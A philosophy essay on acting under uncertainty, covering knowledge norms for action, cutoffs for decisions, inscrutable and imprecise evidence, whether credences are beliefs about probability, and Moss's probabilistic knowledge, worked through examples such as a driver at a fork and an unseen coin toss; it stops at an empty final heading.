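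People can fail to know their own epistemic probabilities. Ines, the clerk with the damaged parcel, failed because she had forgotten to think about the memo, and a moment's reflection would have corrected that. Williamson thinks that even careful reflection cannot fix some failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* calls a state luminous if, roughly, nobody can be in it without being in a position to know that she is. Williamson argues that knowing is not luminous, because a person can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it. Epistemic probabilities depend on what a person knows, so she can be wrong or unsure about them too.

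An example shows how this affects a cutoff. Suppose there is a decent but dull inn at the fork. Eating there is a loss of 1, and driving left to find no restaurant is a loss of 10, because everything else will have closed by then. The cutoff for driving on is therefore 0.9. The driver's evidence that the restaurant is on the left is a half-remembered description, a faded advertisement and the word of a man who seemed reliable. She can judge the probability this evidence supports only to within 0.03, meaning that it could easily have been up to 0.03 higher or lower without her noticing any difference.

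Suppose that the probability is 0.92 and she correctly believes that it is at least 0.90. It could easily have been 0.89, and then she would have had the same impression and believed the same thing falsely. So her belief isn't safe, and if knowledge requires safety, she doesn't know that the probability meets the cutoff. For her to know this, the probability must be at least 0.93, so that her belief would still be true if the probability were 0.03 lower.

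If the probability is 0.91, driving on has an expected loss of 0.9 and the inn has a loss of 1. Anyone who goes by epistemic probabilities will say that she should drive on. A Bayesian who goes by credences will say that she should drive on if her credence is 0.93 and eat at the inn if it is 0.89. Hawthorne and Stanley can say that driving on is the rational choice but that she may not give "it's at least 90% likely" as her reason. She knows that the probability is at least 0.88, but this doesn't justify driving on, because at 0.88 she would be better off at the inn. On a stricter view, she may drive on only if she knows that the probability clears the cutoff. She doesn't know this, so on that view she should eat at the inn.

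The strict view adds little to her expected loss, 0.1 at a probability of 0.91 and at most 0.3 anywhere between 0.90 and 0.93. But it is harder to justify than it looks. If the probability is in that range and she goes to the inn because she thinks it is below 0.90, she is mistaken. She knows it is below 0.90 only when it is below 0.87. From 0.87 up to 0.93 she doesn't know which side of the cutoff it is on, so she has no better claim to abstain than to act. The danger of driving on is already the reason the cutoff is 0.9 and not 0.5, so counting it again as a reason to stay at the inn when in doubt needs a further argument.

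Going by credences may not avoid the difficulty. Hawthorne and Stanley, borrowing from Williamson, describe someone who feels cold and very slowly warms up. There is a last moment at which she is certain that she feels cold, and she may be unable to tell which moment it is. A Bayesian will say that she should bet on feeling cold at any odds at that moment but not afterwards. So a person can fail to know her own credence, and a rule that uses credences can also leave her unable to tell what it recommends.

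### The probability of the probability

Raising the cutoff to 0.93 would not give the driver the knowledge she lacks. To know that the probability clears 0.93, she would need it to be at least 0.96, which is also what she would need to know that she knows it clears 0.90. One more layer of knowledge would require 0.99, and another would require 1.02, which is impossible. If acting required her to know that she knew, and so on without end, she could never drive on. But the knowledge norm requires only that she know her reason, so it avoids this regress.

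She risks a regress if she falls back on weaker reasons. At 0.91 she can't use "it's at least 90% likely", so she might try "it's likely that it's at least 90% likely". But under the norm she must know this too, and she may again be unable to tell. She could then add a third layer of probability. She can stop the regress by relying on plainer facts. She knows what the man told her and what the advertisement said, and she can drive on because of those, provided she weighs them well.

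Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, shows how large the gap can be between knowing something and knowing that one knows it. In his smallest model, a person is in one of three equally probable positions in a row, x, y and z. She can rule out a position only if it is neither her own nor next to her own. At x, she knows that she isn't at z. At y, she doesn't know this, because z is next to her. But at x she can't rule out being at y, so she doesn't know that she knows she isn't at z.

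In this model, the probability of a claim is the share of the positions she can't rule out in which the claim is true. At x, she can't rule out x or y, so the probability that she isn't at z is 1, but the probability that she knows this is only 1/2. Williamson makes the second probability as small as he likes by adding more versions of y. If there are 99 of them, and she can't tell them from x or from one another, then at x she still knows that she isn't at z, but the probability that she knows it is 1/100.

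If an action goes wrong only at z and her cutoff for taking it is 0.995, she clears the cutoff at x, because the probability that she isn't at z is 1. She falls short at any version of y, because she can't rule out any of the 101 positions and only one of them is z, so the probability is 100/101, or about 0.990. So at x she clears the cutoff, although it is 99% probable on her evidence that she doesn't. Williamson uses the term "improbable rationality" for cases like this, in which doing something is rational even though it is almost certain, on one's evidence, that it isn't.

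If she averaged the probabilities that she might have and acted on the result, she would hold back at x, even though her actual probability is high enough to act on. The average there is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 100/101, which again is about 0.990 and below the cutoff. Anyone who prefers the average has to explain why second-level probabilities should overrule first-level ones, and why third-level ones shouldn't then overrule the second. All these levels can be defined; Williamson compares this to applying a mathematical function twice, which requires no new definition. But calculating expected value requires only the first level, and I see no argument in the model for going higher.

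The person at x also has a reason that the norm allows. She knows that she isn't at z, so she may act on that without knowing any probability. But she can't know that she is complying with the norm.

Unlike real people, the person in this model knows every logical consequence of what she knows. Williamson argues that this difference doesn't matter, because reasoning badly would not make up for poor eyesight. If evidence can mislead even a perfect reasoner about what she knows, it can also mislead people who reason less well. He also gives the more lifelike example of an examinee who answers history questions correctly but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten that he was taught the material. Some philosophers will deny that the examinee knows the answers, so Williamson prefers the model, which doesn't depend on that judgment.

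### Is knowing the probability too much to ask?

In *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*, Cresto (2010) questions the general norm's application to probabilities, but not the norm itself. As she states the requirement, someone who acts on a partial belief in p must know that the probability of p, given their total knowledge, is r, for some number r. Cresto finds it problematic to demand that people know such a claim before they use it as a reason.

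If r has to be an exact figure, a driver who can tell the probability only to within 0.03 can't meet the demand, because she never knows that it is exactly 0.91. But Hawthorne and Stanley also allow her to know just that one road is more likely, or likely enough, and she can know this if the probability is above the cutoff by more than 0.03. At the original fork, where anything above 0.5 is enough, a probability a little over 0.53 will do, and the 0.6 that she got from five strangers is comfortably higher.

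Even this weaker demand can, oddly, be harder to meet than knowing where the restaurant is, which might take only a glance at a sign. The claim that the restaurant is at least 90% likely to be on the left is about her total knowledge, so to know it she needs some grasp of everything she knows that bears on the question, including whether any of it suggests otherwise. Ines lacked that grasp. People fall back on probabilities because they can't get the knowledge they would like, and it seems harsh to hold them to a harder requirement when they do.

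The objection is most persuasive when time is short. Hawthorne and Stanley consider someone who is 0.4 confident of rain and grabs an umbrella as she rushes out, without time to find out how likely rain is. They say she breaks the norm but has an understandable reason. They compare her to a man with inconsistent beliefs who is attacked by an axe murderer. He is right to defend himself before sorting out his beliefs, but they are still inconsistent. Hawthorne and Stanley can't say that a more important norm of action overrides theirs, as Williamson says about urgent assertions, because theirs is supposed to cover action in general.

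I don't find the comparison convincing. The man ought to correct his inconsistency when he has time, but the woman with the umbrella may have nothing to correct, since an hour with the weather forecasts might lead her to do the same thing. Finding out the probability would have taken her more effort than carrying the umbrella. She may not even need an excuse. If she noticed that the sky was dark, that plain fact can serve as her reason, by the same reply that Hawthorne and Stanley give for the child and the five strangers.

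In *Knowledge in Action* (2013), Jonathan Weisberg argues that knowledge norms and Bayesian decision theory conflict less than the objectors suppose, because practical reasoning can use both knowledge and credences. On his view, a credence sometimes amounts to a belief about a chance, and then it can be knowledge in the way Hawthorne and Stanley want. (Whether credences ever are such beliefs is a question for the next section.) When a credence isn't a belief about a chance, the person must at least know that something *may* happen, and her credence determines how much weight she gives that possibility. The woman with the umbrella knows that it may rain, and she gives rain a weight of 0.4.

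This is a more natural description of what she does, but it makes the knowledge requirement very easy to satisfy. The driver outside the inn knows that the restaurant may be on the left and that it may not be. That is equally true at 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99, so she can't use it to decide whether to drive on. She has to rely on her credence. A reckless driver with a credence of 0.99 and evidence that supports 0.6 would know the same two possibilities, so Weisberg needs some further standard for the weights if he is to criticise the reckless driver.

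Moritz Schulz offers another compromise, on which reliance comes in degrees. To rely fully on a proposition is to ignore the possibility that it is false. Someone who throws away her lottery ticket, for example, relies fully on the proposition that it will lose. Partial reliance gives some weight to both possibilities. The knowledge norm applies only to full reliance. Jane relies partially on the proposition that it will rain, so she doesn't violate the norm, and she doesn't need a belief about chances or even the concept of chance. The view has the advantage of accepting Jane's own account of what she acts on, which is a graded attitude to rain.

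But partial reliance presumably needs a norm of its own. One candidate is that people should give a proposition a weight equal to its epistemic probability. Under this norm, a driver who gives the left road a weight of 0.91 when that is the right weight does nothing wrong, even if she arrived at it by luck. Requiring her to know that 0.91 is the right weight would rule out luck, but it would also bring back the demand that Cresto finds problematic.

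Schulz (2021), in *Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief*, discusses a different scale, Williamson's ranking of outright beliefs by the stakes at which a person will still rely on them. He argues that stronger beliefs aim at stronger levels of knowledge. If a stronger level means knowing that one knows, the driver needs a higher probability to reach it. At 0.93, she can believe and know that the probability is at least 0.90, but if her stakes called for knowing that she knew this, she would need 0.96. This could justify some extra caution, but only if the stakes do more than set the cutoff.

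### Putting knowledge into the calculation

One could also drop the requirement that people know the probability and let their knowledge determine it. Fassio and Gao examine theories of this kind in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?* Such a theory starts with a suitable prior probability for each proposition and updates it on everything the person knows, which gives P(p|K). Whatever she knows therefore has a probability of 1. She should then maximise expected value with these probabilities. If the probability is 0.91, the driver should go on to the restaurant, whether or not she can tell that it is high enough.

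Part of the appeal of acting on known probabilities is that it looks like a good compromise between relying on objective chances and relying on credences. Objective chances can depend on facts that people can't be expected to take into account. If there is a high objective chance of rain today but everything a man knows, including the forecast, suggests that it will stay dry, it seems irrational for him to carry an umbrella. Credences depend too much on the person's own state of mind. Fassio and Gao quote an example of Daniel Greco's in which someone is completely convinced that Martians are targeting him and buys large quantities of tin foil to make protective hats. His purchases may fit his credences, but they are still irrational. He doesn't know that there are any Martians, so a theory based on knowledge needn't count his purchases as rational.

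Fassio and Gao reply with the case of Grace, who is searching for her keys and remembers leaving them somewhere in the dining room. They are in plain sight on an otherwise empty table, but she looks straight at them without noticing them and goes on searching elsewhere. She has learned nothing new, so if there are ten places where the keys might be, the probability that they are on the table is still about 0.1. The theory therefore implies that she is right to go on looking elsewhere. Fassio and Gao think the only rational thing to do is pick up the keys.

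Grace never had any information that favoured the table, so it doesn't help a defender to say that seeing the table destroys some of what she knew about where the keys could be. If she loses her knowledge that the keys are in the dining room, there are more places where they might be, and the probability for the table can only fall. Fassio and Gao admit that some philosophers find nothing irrational in her search, so the case isn't decisive, but it still gives some reason to doubt that P(p|K) avoids the faults of credences.

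They also argue that decision theory explains less about ordinary criticism than principles like Hawthorne and Stanley's do. Suppose a passenger tells the driver at 0.91, "you didn't know it was likely enough". The Action-Knowledge Principle makes this a fair complaint about her reason, but decision theory alone gives no grounds for it, because the probability was in fact high enough. Hawthorne and Stanley want the theory to determine what she should do and the principle to explain why she may do it.

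Grace's problem can also arise at the fork. Suppose three of five strangers pointed left, but a signpost beside the road points right. The driver looks at the sign and fails to take it in. What she knows still favours left, so she may turn left under the theory. If she had read the same sign last week and not thought of it, as Ines didn't think of the memo, it would count against turning left, because she would still know what it said. It is strange that she should have to answer for what is in her memory but not for what is in front of her eyes.

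## Credence when one cannot tell what the evidence supports

Amy is on holiday and wonders whether a parcel has reached her porch. The depot programmed its computer to send the parcel out if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3, and to hold it back if the number ends in 7 or 9. (Every prime above 5 ends in one of those four digits.) The computer follows this program 19 times in 20 and otherwise does the opposite. Amy knows all this but hasn't worked out the last digit.

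Since the digit follows from arithmetic that Amy can do, her evidence settles it. The epistemic probability that the parcel has arrived is therefore 0.95 if the digit is 1 or 3, and 0.05 if it is 7 or 9. She has no idea which, so a credence of 0.5 seems right:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Yet she is certain that the probability is nowhere near 0.5. Philosophers call such evidence inscrutable. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, adapts the example from one by Jason Konek. In Lennertz's version, the computer makes no errors, so the probability is exactly 1 or 0.

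Amy could ask a neighbour to fetch the parcel. Suppose a wasted trip is a loss of 9 and leaving a delivered parcel outside is a loss of 1. If p is the probability that the parcel has arrived, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) if she asks and p if she doesn't. These are equal when p is 0.9, so the cutoff is 0.9. At a credence of 0.5, the expected loss is 4.5 if she asks and 0.5 if she doesn't, so she doesn't ask.

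The digit is easy to find. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. So 2^82,589,933 ends in 2, and the prime, which is one less, ends in 1. The probability was 0.95 all along. The expected loss was therefore 0.45 from asking and 0.95 from not asking, so Amy's evidence favoured acting, although she abstained.

This does not seem to be a fault in the cutoff. Over many such parcels, half with each kind of digit, Amy's average loss would be 0.5 if she never asked, 4.5 if she always asked, and 0.25 if she worked out the digit each time. So while she can't tell the two kinds apart, she is right not to ask. At most, one could criticise her for skipping a calculation that would have saved her 0.25 on average, and that is fair only if the calculation is easy.

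Under a rule that goes by epistemic probabilities, Amy should ask, just as the driver at 0.91 should drive on. But the driver had little to lose from a small misjudgment, whereas if Amy asks and the probability is really 0.05, her expected loss is 8.55. The knowledge norm has an awkward result too, because Amy can't give "it's about 50% likely" as her reason for not disturbing the neighbour. That claim is false, so she doesn't know it. She needs a plainer reason, such as that she can't tell whether the parcel is likely to have arrived.

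### Is a credence a belief about a probability?

If a credence of 0.92 is a belief that the probability is 0.92, then the credence can be true or false, safe or lucky, and perhaps knowledge. Amy seems to be a counterexample to this view of credence, since her credence is 0.5 but she believes that the probability is something else.

The thesis needs the right kind of probability. Amy's credence isn't a belief about an objective chance, because she knows that the parcel has either arrived or not, so the chance is now 0 or 1. David Christensen, whose arguments Lennertz reports, also rules out frequencies and Amy's own confidence. There is no obvious record of similar parcels for her to have in mind, and she isn't wondering about a hypothetical one. Her credence of 0.5 also can't consist in believing that she has a credence of 0.5, because that would be circular, and the belief would be about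 her mind rather than the parcel.

None of this excludes epistemic probability, which defenders of the thesis usually call evidential probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that all credences are beliefs about epistemic probability, beginning with evidence from ordinary speech. In "Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain", the number is part of what Willem thinks, not a measure of how strongly he thinks it. Verbs like "doubt" do describe strength, but English has no separate verbs for 90% and 91% confidence. Assertion seems to work the same way. Someone who says that it will probably rain asserts outright that rain is likely, rather than partly asserting that it will rain, and a listener who trusts her can believe exactly what she said.

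The thesis would also explain why people can't tell precisely how confident they are. If confidence were a quantity in the mind, it should have an exact size, but a belief can leave the figure open, much as Conan Doyle made Sherlock Holmes tall without giving his height. The thesis also gives a simple explanation of why it is irrational to be more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", because the two beliefs can't both be true. Bayesians who reject the thesis usually explain this through decision theory, which seems a roundabout way to explain a mistake in reasoning. Lennertz notes that the simple explanation works only if the everyday notion of probability obeys the mathematical laws.

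The evidence from speech shows that people have beliefs about probability, which few would deny. It is weaker evidence that they have no other kind of credence, because someone might express a feeling of confidence by stating the belief about probability that goes with it.

Christensen and others object that a person can be confident that it will rain while having only the concepts needed to think that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that beliefs can depend on things the believer never thinks about. A child's belief that it is noon is right or wrong depending on the time zone, even if the child has never heard of time zones. Similarly, a belief about what is likely can depend on evidence without being about evidence. They accept that anyone with a credence must have the concept of chance. This makes Schiffer's worry about animals and small children more serious, because on this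 view those who lack the concept have no credences.

### What Amy believes

One reply to Amy's case, which Buchanan and Dogramaci take from Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson, is that she has beliefs about two different probabilities. Their example is Fred, who has a credence of 0.5 in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers. Fred knows that the conjecture's objective probability is 0 or 1, but he believes that its evidential probability is 0.5. Buchanan and Dogramaci add a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely. She knows that a drug is stopping her from interpreting the data properly, so she adopts a credence of 0.5 in rain. The data alone may support 0.95, but her total evidence, which includes the fact that she is drugged, may support 0.5.

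This is plausible for the meteorologist, because the drug is a further fact about her situation, but it is less plausible for Fred and Amy. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that the evidential probability of a proposition matches the credence of an ideally rational thinker with the same evidence. Such a thinker would presumably have worked out the last digit of the prime, so the probability for Amy should be 0.95. To get 0.5, they would have to count her failure to do the arithmetic as evidence about the parcel. Her credence would then match the probability and her evidence would no longer be inscrutable, but a decider could change what her evidence supports by being bad at arithmetic.

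Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts*, rather than believes, that the probability is 0.5. To accept a proposition, in a sense he takes from Michael Bratman, is to take it for granted for the purpose of some inquiry or decision, without being committed to its truth. Someone working out where a water balloon will land may accept Newton's laws while believing that Einstein's are correct. Amy's case is closer to that of Zelda, who is calculating a tip for a table of five as her parking meter runs out. Her complicated method keeps giving either $45 or $55, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each person for $10, although she is sure that $50 is wrong.

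Lennertz offers two ways to develop this. On the first, accepting that the probability is 0.5 is itself a credence of 0.5, so every credence is still a thought about probability, though not always a belief. On the second, only beliefs about probability are credences, so Amy has no credence of 0.5. She merely bets and plans as if she had one, which would explain why people think she does.

Lennertz leans towards the second option, because it is unclear that acceptances have to be consistent in the way credences do. If Amy accepted both that the parcel is 45% likely to have arrived and that it is 55% likely, neither figure would justify asking the neighbour. The two would conflict only over some other choice, such as a bet at even odds. He leaves open whether that possible conflict makes her irrational now.

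Both versions avoid the contradiction, but they need to explain why 0.5 is the figure to accept. Suppose that three of the four digits would have sent the parcel out. Amy should then act on 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 look like credences about the digit, and they can't be beliefs about its epistemic probability, since she knows that this is 0 or 1. Lennertz could say that she accepts these weights too, because she knows that three of the four digits would have sent the parcel out. That is reasonable, but the weights then depend mostly on a fact about the digits and on her sense of how much that fact should count, and this sense is very like an ordinary, irreducible credence.

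### The triviality results

Several proofs, known as triviality results, also challenge the view that credences are beliefs about probabilities. They seem to show that if this view were true, a rational person could be only 0% or 100% confident of anything. *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities* (Lennertz 2023) sets out the simplest of these proofs, which is by Mark Schroeder.

Suppose there is a proposition q that a rational person believes exactly when her credence that the parcel has arrived is 0.5. If q is compatible with the parcel's having arrived, someone could be certain of both, so she would believe q while her credence that the parcel has arrived was 1. Likewise, if q is compatible with the parcel's not having arrived, someone could believe q while her credence was 0. If q is compatible with neither, it is a contradiction, and no rational person believes it, even if her credence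 is 0.5. So there is no such q, and the same reasoning works for any credence strictly between 0 and 1.

Lennertz thinks the proof is sound but doesn't refute the thesis, because it shows only that no single proposition is what everyone with a credence of 0.5 believes, whatever their evidence. But "it's 50% likely" can express different propositions on different occasions, as "I'm sitting on the couch now" does. On his view, Amy believes that the probability is 0.5 given her current evidence. Someone who is certain that the parcel has arrived has different evidence, so to have a credence of 0.5 she would have to believe a different proposition, which she doesn't believe.

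Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be on the porch, in the hall or still at the depot, so the probability that it has arrived is 2/3. If Amy learns either that it isn't in the hall or that it isn't on the porch, the probability falls to 1/2. Her credence would be the same in both cases, but the belief that constitutes it would be about different evidence.

This seems enough to answer Schroeder's proof, though not to establish the thesis. Lennertz admits that he has no general proof that suitable propositions always exist. His model also leaves out credences about probabilities, which matter to someone unsure whether her confidence is above a cutoff.

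Letting the proposition vary also makes disagreement harder to explain. If one clerk says a break in transit is 92% likely and another, who has read a memo about false complaints, says 60%, each may be right about their own evidence. Lennertz suggests that such speakers may be presupposing that they share their evidence, or may be disagreeing about something they convey without strictly saying it. Buchanan and Dogramaci prefer to say that no body of evidence is privileged, and that everyone should assess likelihood claims by the evidence they have now. On this view, the clerk who read the memo should call the other's claim false.

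That restores the disagreement but fits badly with a knowledge norm. Suppose an inspector later discovers that the parcel broke in the customer's kitchen. On her evidence, the first clerk's belief that the parcel was at least 90% likely to have broken in transit is false, so she has to deny that the clerk knew it. In hindsight, every refund for a parcel that wasn't damaged in transit would violate the norm. On Lennertz's version, the belief was about the clerk's evidence at the time, so the inspector can agree that it was true.

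### Clearing the cutoff without a belief that one has cleared it

Inscrutable evidence can also push a credence above a cutoff. Primes with at least two digits can end in 40 different pairs of digits, 01, 03, 07, 09, 11 and so on. Suppose that the depot's computer sends the parcel out for 38 of these endings and holds it back for two, with the same rate of error. Amy still hasn't done the sum, and she treats the endings as equally likely. Her credence that the parcel has arrived should be

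0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

This is above the cutoff of 0.9. Asking the neighbour has an expected loss of 0.855 and not asking has one of 0.905, so she should ask. But she is certain that the probability is either 0.95 or 0.05, not 0.905. She is 95% confident that it is 0.95, but she doesn't know this any more than someone with a lottery ticket knows that it will lose.

If credences are beliefs about probabilities, anyone whose credence clears a cutoff has a belief that may or may not be knowledge, and a defender of the knowledge norm can ask whether it is. If Amy only accepts the figure of 0.905, she doesn't know it, and Lennertz agrees that people in her position lack such knowledge because what they accept isn't true. If credences aren't beliefs about probabilities, a credence can clear the cutoff without any such belief, and whatever knowledge the norm requires has to come from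 elsewhere. Amy does know how many endings would send the parcel out and how often the computer errs, and she may act on those facts.

### A credence from 0.80 to 0.95

Sometimes the evidence doesn't seem to support any exact degree of confidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think an onlooker's credence that the next object will be toothpaste should be imprecise, covering a range of values.

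Suppose Ines, the clerk, receives a damage complaint from a depot she has never dealt with, and her credence that the parcel broke in transit ranges from 0.80 to 0.95. With her cutoff still at 0.9, the cost rule favours paying at the top of her range and abstaining at the bottom, so it doesn't determine what she should do.

It may seem natural to let her do either. Elga argues that this is too permissive, using a pair of bets. His own range is 10% to 80%, but he notes that a suitable pair exists for any range. For Ines, the bets could be these:

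| | The parcel broke in transit | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $1 | win $15 |
| Second bet | win $2 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $1 | win $5 |

She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and she cares only about the money. Taking both guarantees a profit. The first bet is worth taking at any credence up to about 0.94, and the second at any credence from about 0.83, so with a precise credence she would take at least one. But if she may use any value in her range for each bet, she may refuse the first by using 0.95 and the second by using 0.80. Elga finds it absurd that a rational person could turn down a sure gain, and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences.

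A cautious rule, on which Ines acts only if her whole range is above the cutoff, has the same problem. Under this rule she should abstain from paying the refund, but she should also refuse both bets, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in the range. Elga also considers using the midpoint of the range, which for Ines is 0.875, so she should abstain. The midpoint rule never allows her to refuse both bets, but Elga objects that it makes imprecise credences pointless. If her evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it is strange that it should fix an exact price for every bet.

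Sarah Moss answers that someone with imprecise credences has to *identify* with one precise credence in her range whenever she acts, but may later identify with another. In Moss's example, a woman can't tell whether her elderly mother would be happier living with her or with her sister in a distant city. One day she leans towards her own home and refuses to swap five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles, because her mother would use the bus. The next day she leans towards her sister's and refuses to swap 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, because she would need to fly there. Making both trades would have gained her a ticket, but it seems harsh to call her irrational for changing her mind overnight. Moss thinks refusing both of Elga's bets is different, because people can't normally change their minds as quickly as that would require.

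Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, explains identifying with a figure as a kind of acceptance. If Ines identifies with 0.92, she accepts for this decision that the probability is 0.92, while her credence remains imprecise. A person may then act only in line with what she rationally accepts. How quickly she switches figures no longer matters in itself. Switching back and forth within one inquiry is irrational because it defeats the purpose of accepting anything, but she may accept different figures in different inquiries, even at the same time.

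Unlike Moss's rule, Lennertz's account sometimes lets people accept a figure outside their range. Suppose a fan's evidence makes it either 99% or 1% likely that her team won, and she can't tell which. A correct guess wins $100, and for $20 she can phone a friend who knows the result, so phoning is worth $80. At either 0.99 or 0.01, guessing without phoning is worth $99, so neither figure supports the call. If she accepts 0.5, guessing is worth only $50 and she should phone, which is surely the sensible choice. But Lennertz's account also lets her accept 0.99 and guess. He calls that foolhardy more than irrational, which is a mild verdict given that she can't tell which figure her evidence supports.

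The same leniency is a problem at a cutoff. Ines can accept 0.92 and pay, or accept 0.85 and abstain. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's view, her imprecise credence may be a belief that the probability lies between 0.80 and 0.95, but even if she knows this, it gives her no reason to prefer either choice. If she may pick the figure, the cutoff no longer constrains her in the cases where she most needs guidance. A shop could fix this by telling its clerks to use the midpoint. This house rule is compatible with Elga's complaint that vague evidence can't make an exact price rationally compulsory, because the shop needn't claim that the evidence requires the midpoint.

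## Whether a credence about an unseen coin can be knowledge

Rosa has tested a coin in every way she can think of and is satisfied that it is fair. She tosses it and covers it without looking. Her credence that it landed heads is 0.5, and few credences are better founded. Unlike Amy, who had a credence of 0.5 only because she hadn't done a calculation, Rosa has no calculation left to do.

Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed can still know facts that bear on the toss, such as that the coin is fair. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, Moss (2018) argues for the bolder claim that a credence about the toss can itself be knowledge, in the same way as a full belief.

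Philosophers have mostly kept the word "knowledge" for full beliefs and asked only whether credences are justified. Moss also denies that Rosa's credence is a belief about some ordinary fact, which makes the thesis more surprising. According to MacFarlane's *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (2019), Moss holds that someone believes heads to be 0.5 likely just by having a credence of 0.5 in heads, and need not believe anything about an objective chance, a frequency, a body of evidence or anybody's confidence.

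Buchanan and Dogramaci, by contrast, think that Rosa has a belief about epistemic probability. On their view, it is easier to say that she has knowledge, because there is a fact for her to be right about, whereas Moss has to explain how a credence can be right at all.

### What Rosa believes

Moss models the content of a credence with probability spaces. A probability space is a set of possibilities together with probabilities for them. "Heads is 0.5 likely" corresponds to the set of all the spaces that give heads a probability of 0.5:

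{P : P(heads) = 0.5}.

The set has many members because two spaces can agree about the coin and disagree about tomorrow's weather. "Heads is more likely than not" corresponds to a different set, {P : P(heads) > 0.5}. Rosa believes one of these contents if the space representing her credences is in that content's set. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of the book, Easwaran (2018) stresses that the spaces are abstract tools for the theorist. They don't stand for objective chances, and Rosa needn't have heard of them.

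A cutoff of 0.9 fits this model because "at least 90% likely" is also a set of probability spaces. Anyone whose credence in a proposition is at least 0.9 thereby believes that it is at least 90% likely. Amy believed this in the version where her credence was 0.905, although she was certain that the epistemic probability was either 0.95 or 0.05. Her beliefs don't conflict, because on Moss's view her credence of 0.905 is not a belief about epistemic probability.

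Plain beliefs become more demanding. In Easwaran's example, to believe that Paris is the largest city in Europe, a person must strictly speaking leave open no possibility in which London is larger. Hardly anyone is that sure. Moss replies that people speak loosely about belief and knowledge, as they do when they say a meeting starts at three o'clock, and that being close enough for present purposes will do. Easwaran prefers this to the Lockean thesis. What counts as close enough can also vary with what people are doing, which is how Moss explains the effect of stakes on talk about knowledge.

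Someone who objects to the sets can still accept that credences can be knowledge. Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, separates this claim from the claim that credences have probabilistic contents, and notes that either could be true without the other. Rosa's credence might be a half-strength attitude to the plain proposition that the coin landed heads, and still be knowledge.

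### The right number by luck

One reason to believe in probabilistic knowledge is that credences can fail to be knowledge in the same way beliefs can. In a Gettier case, a person has a justified true belief but is right only by luck, like the woman who looked at the stopped clock. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, illustrates Moss's idea with a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. One person knows the chance and has a credence of 0.6. Another has the same credence because they share the view of an expert on biased coins. Trusting the expert is reasonable, but this time the expert made up the number without inspecting the coin.

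Both credences are justified and match the coin's real chance of heads, but only the first seems to be knowledge. A cutoff rule treats the two people the same. If a bet wins $10 on heads and loses $12 on tails, the cutoff for taking it is about 0.55, and both should take it, with an expected gain of $1.20. But the expert could easily have said 0.8, and the second person would then have accepted a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $30 on tails. That bet has an expected gain of $2 at 0.8 but an expected loss of $6 at the real chance.

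This is good evidence that credences can be lucky in the way that beliefs can. It is weaker evidence that the first person's credence is itself knowledge, because that person also has ordinary knowledge of the chance, which the second person lacks. A defender of the traditional view could say that this is the only difference between them.

### The coin did land one way or the other

Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something that isn't so. If Rosa knows that heads is 0.5 likely, then heads is 0.5 likely. But the coin is already lying under her hand, and a short argument seems to prove that she can't be right:

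1. The coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed tails, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.
3. If it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.
4. So it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.

Rosa doesn't know that heads is 0.5 likely, because knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. The same reasoning applies to any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so if it is sound, only plain facts can be known.

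Moss argues, and MacFarlane agrees, that the first step is ambiguous. It can mean that "heads or tails" is certain, which Rosa accepts. It can also mean that either heads is certain or tails is certain, which is false while the coin is covered. The argument needs the second reading, because each of the next two steps describes what is likely once one outcome is taken as settled. A probability space that gives heads and tails 0.5 each makes "heads or tails" certain but neither outcome certain.

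The reply answers the argument, but MacFarlane thinks a difficulty remains that no such logical repair can remove. Suppose Rosa is about to lift her hand and look at the coin. She expects to come to know either that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails. Both are incompatible with heads being 0.5 likely. If she now knows that heads is 0.5 likely, then that is true, since knowledge is factive, and whatever she comes to believe on looking must be false. So she has to predict that looking will give her a false belief. Once she has looked, she will instead deny that she ever knew heads was 0.5 likely.

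The prediction is even stranger because she should be willing to pay for a belief that she must now call false. Suppose a correct guess wins $10 and a wrong one wins nothing. Guessing blind is worth $5 and guessing after a look is worth $10, so she should pay up to $5 to look.

MacFarlane can avoid this problem because he holds that the truth of such contents is relative to the information of whoever is assessing them. The belief Rosa will form is false relative to her information now but true relative to the information she will have then, so she can see her later self as doing what a believer should. Moss rejects relative truth, and with it this solution. In her example, a criminal believes that Bond is probably in London when he isn't, and Moss says that this belief is justified but "not true for her, or indeed true in any sense".

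Perhaps Rosa can likewise say that her later self will be justified, though wrong. MacFarlane doubts even this. A justified belief must be formed in a way that should lead to truth, and Rosa must judge truth by her present information. Her later self will use different information, so to Rosa now the method is unreliable, and any true belief it yields looks like an accident.

This seems a real problem. Lennertz avoids it without making truth relative. On his view, Rosa now believes that heads is 0.5 likely *given her present evidence*, and that stays true after she lifts her hand. Moss can't say this, because she denies that credences are about evidence. The problem also matters for cutoffs, since deferring a case often means sending it to someone who can look, and the decider needs to be able to think that this person will get it right.

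### What would make the credence false in a close case?

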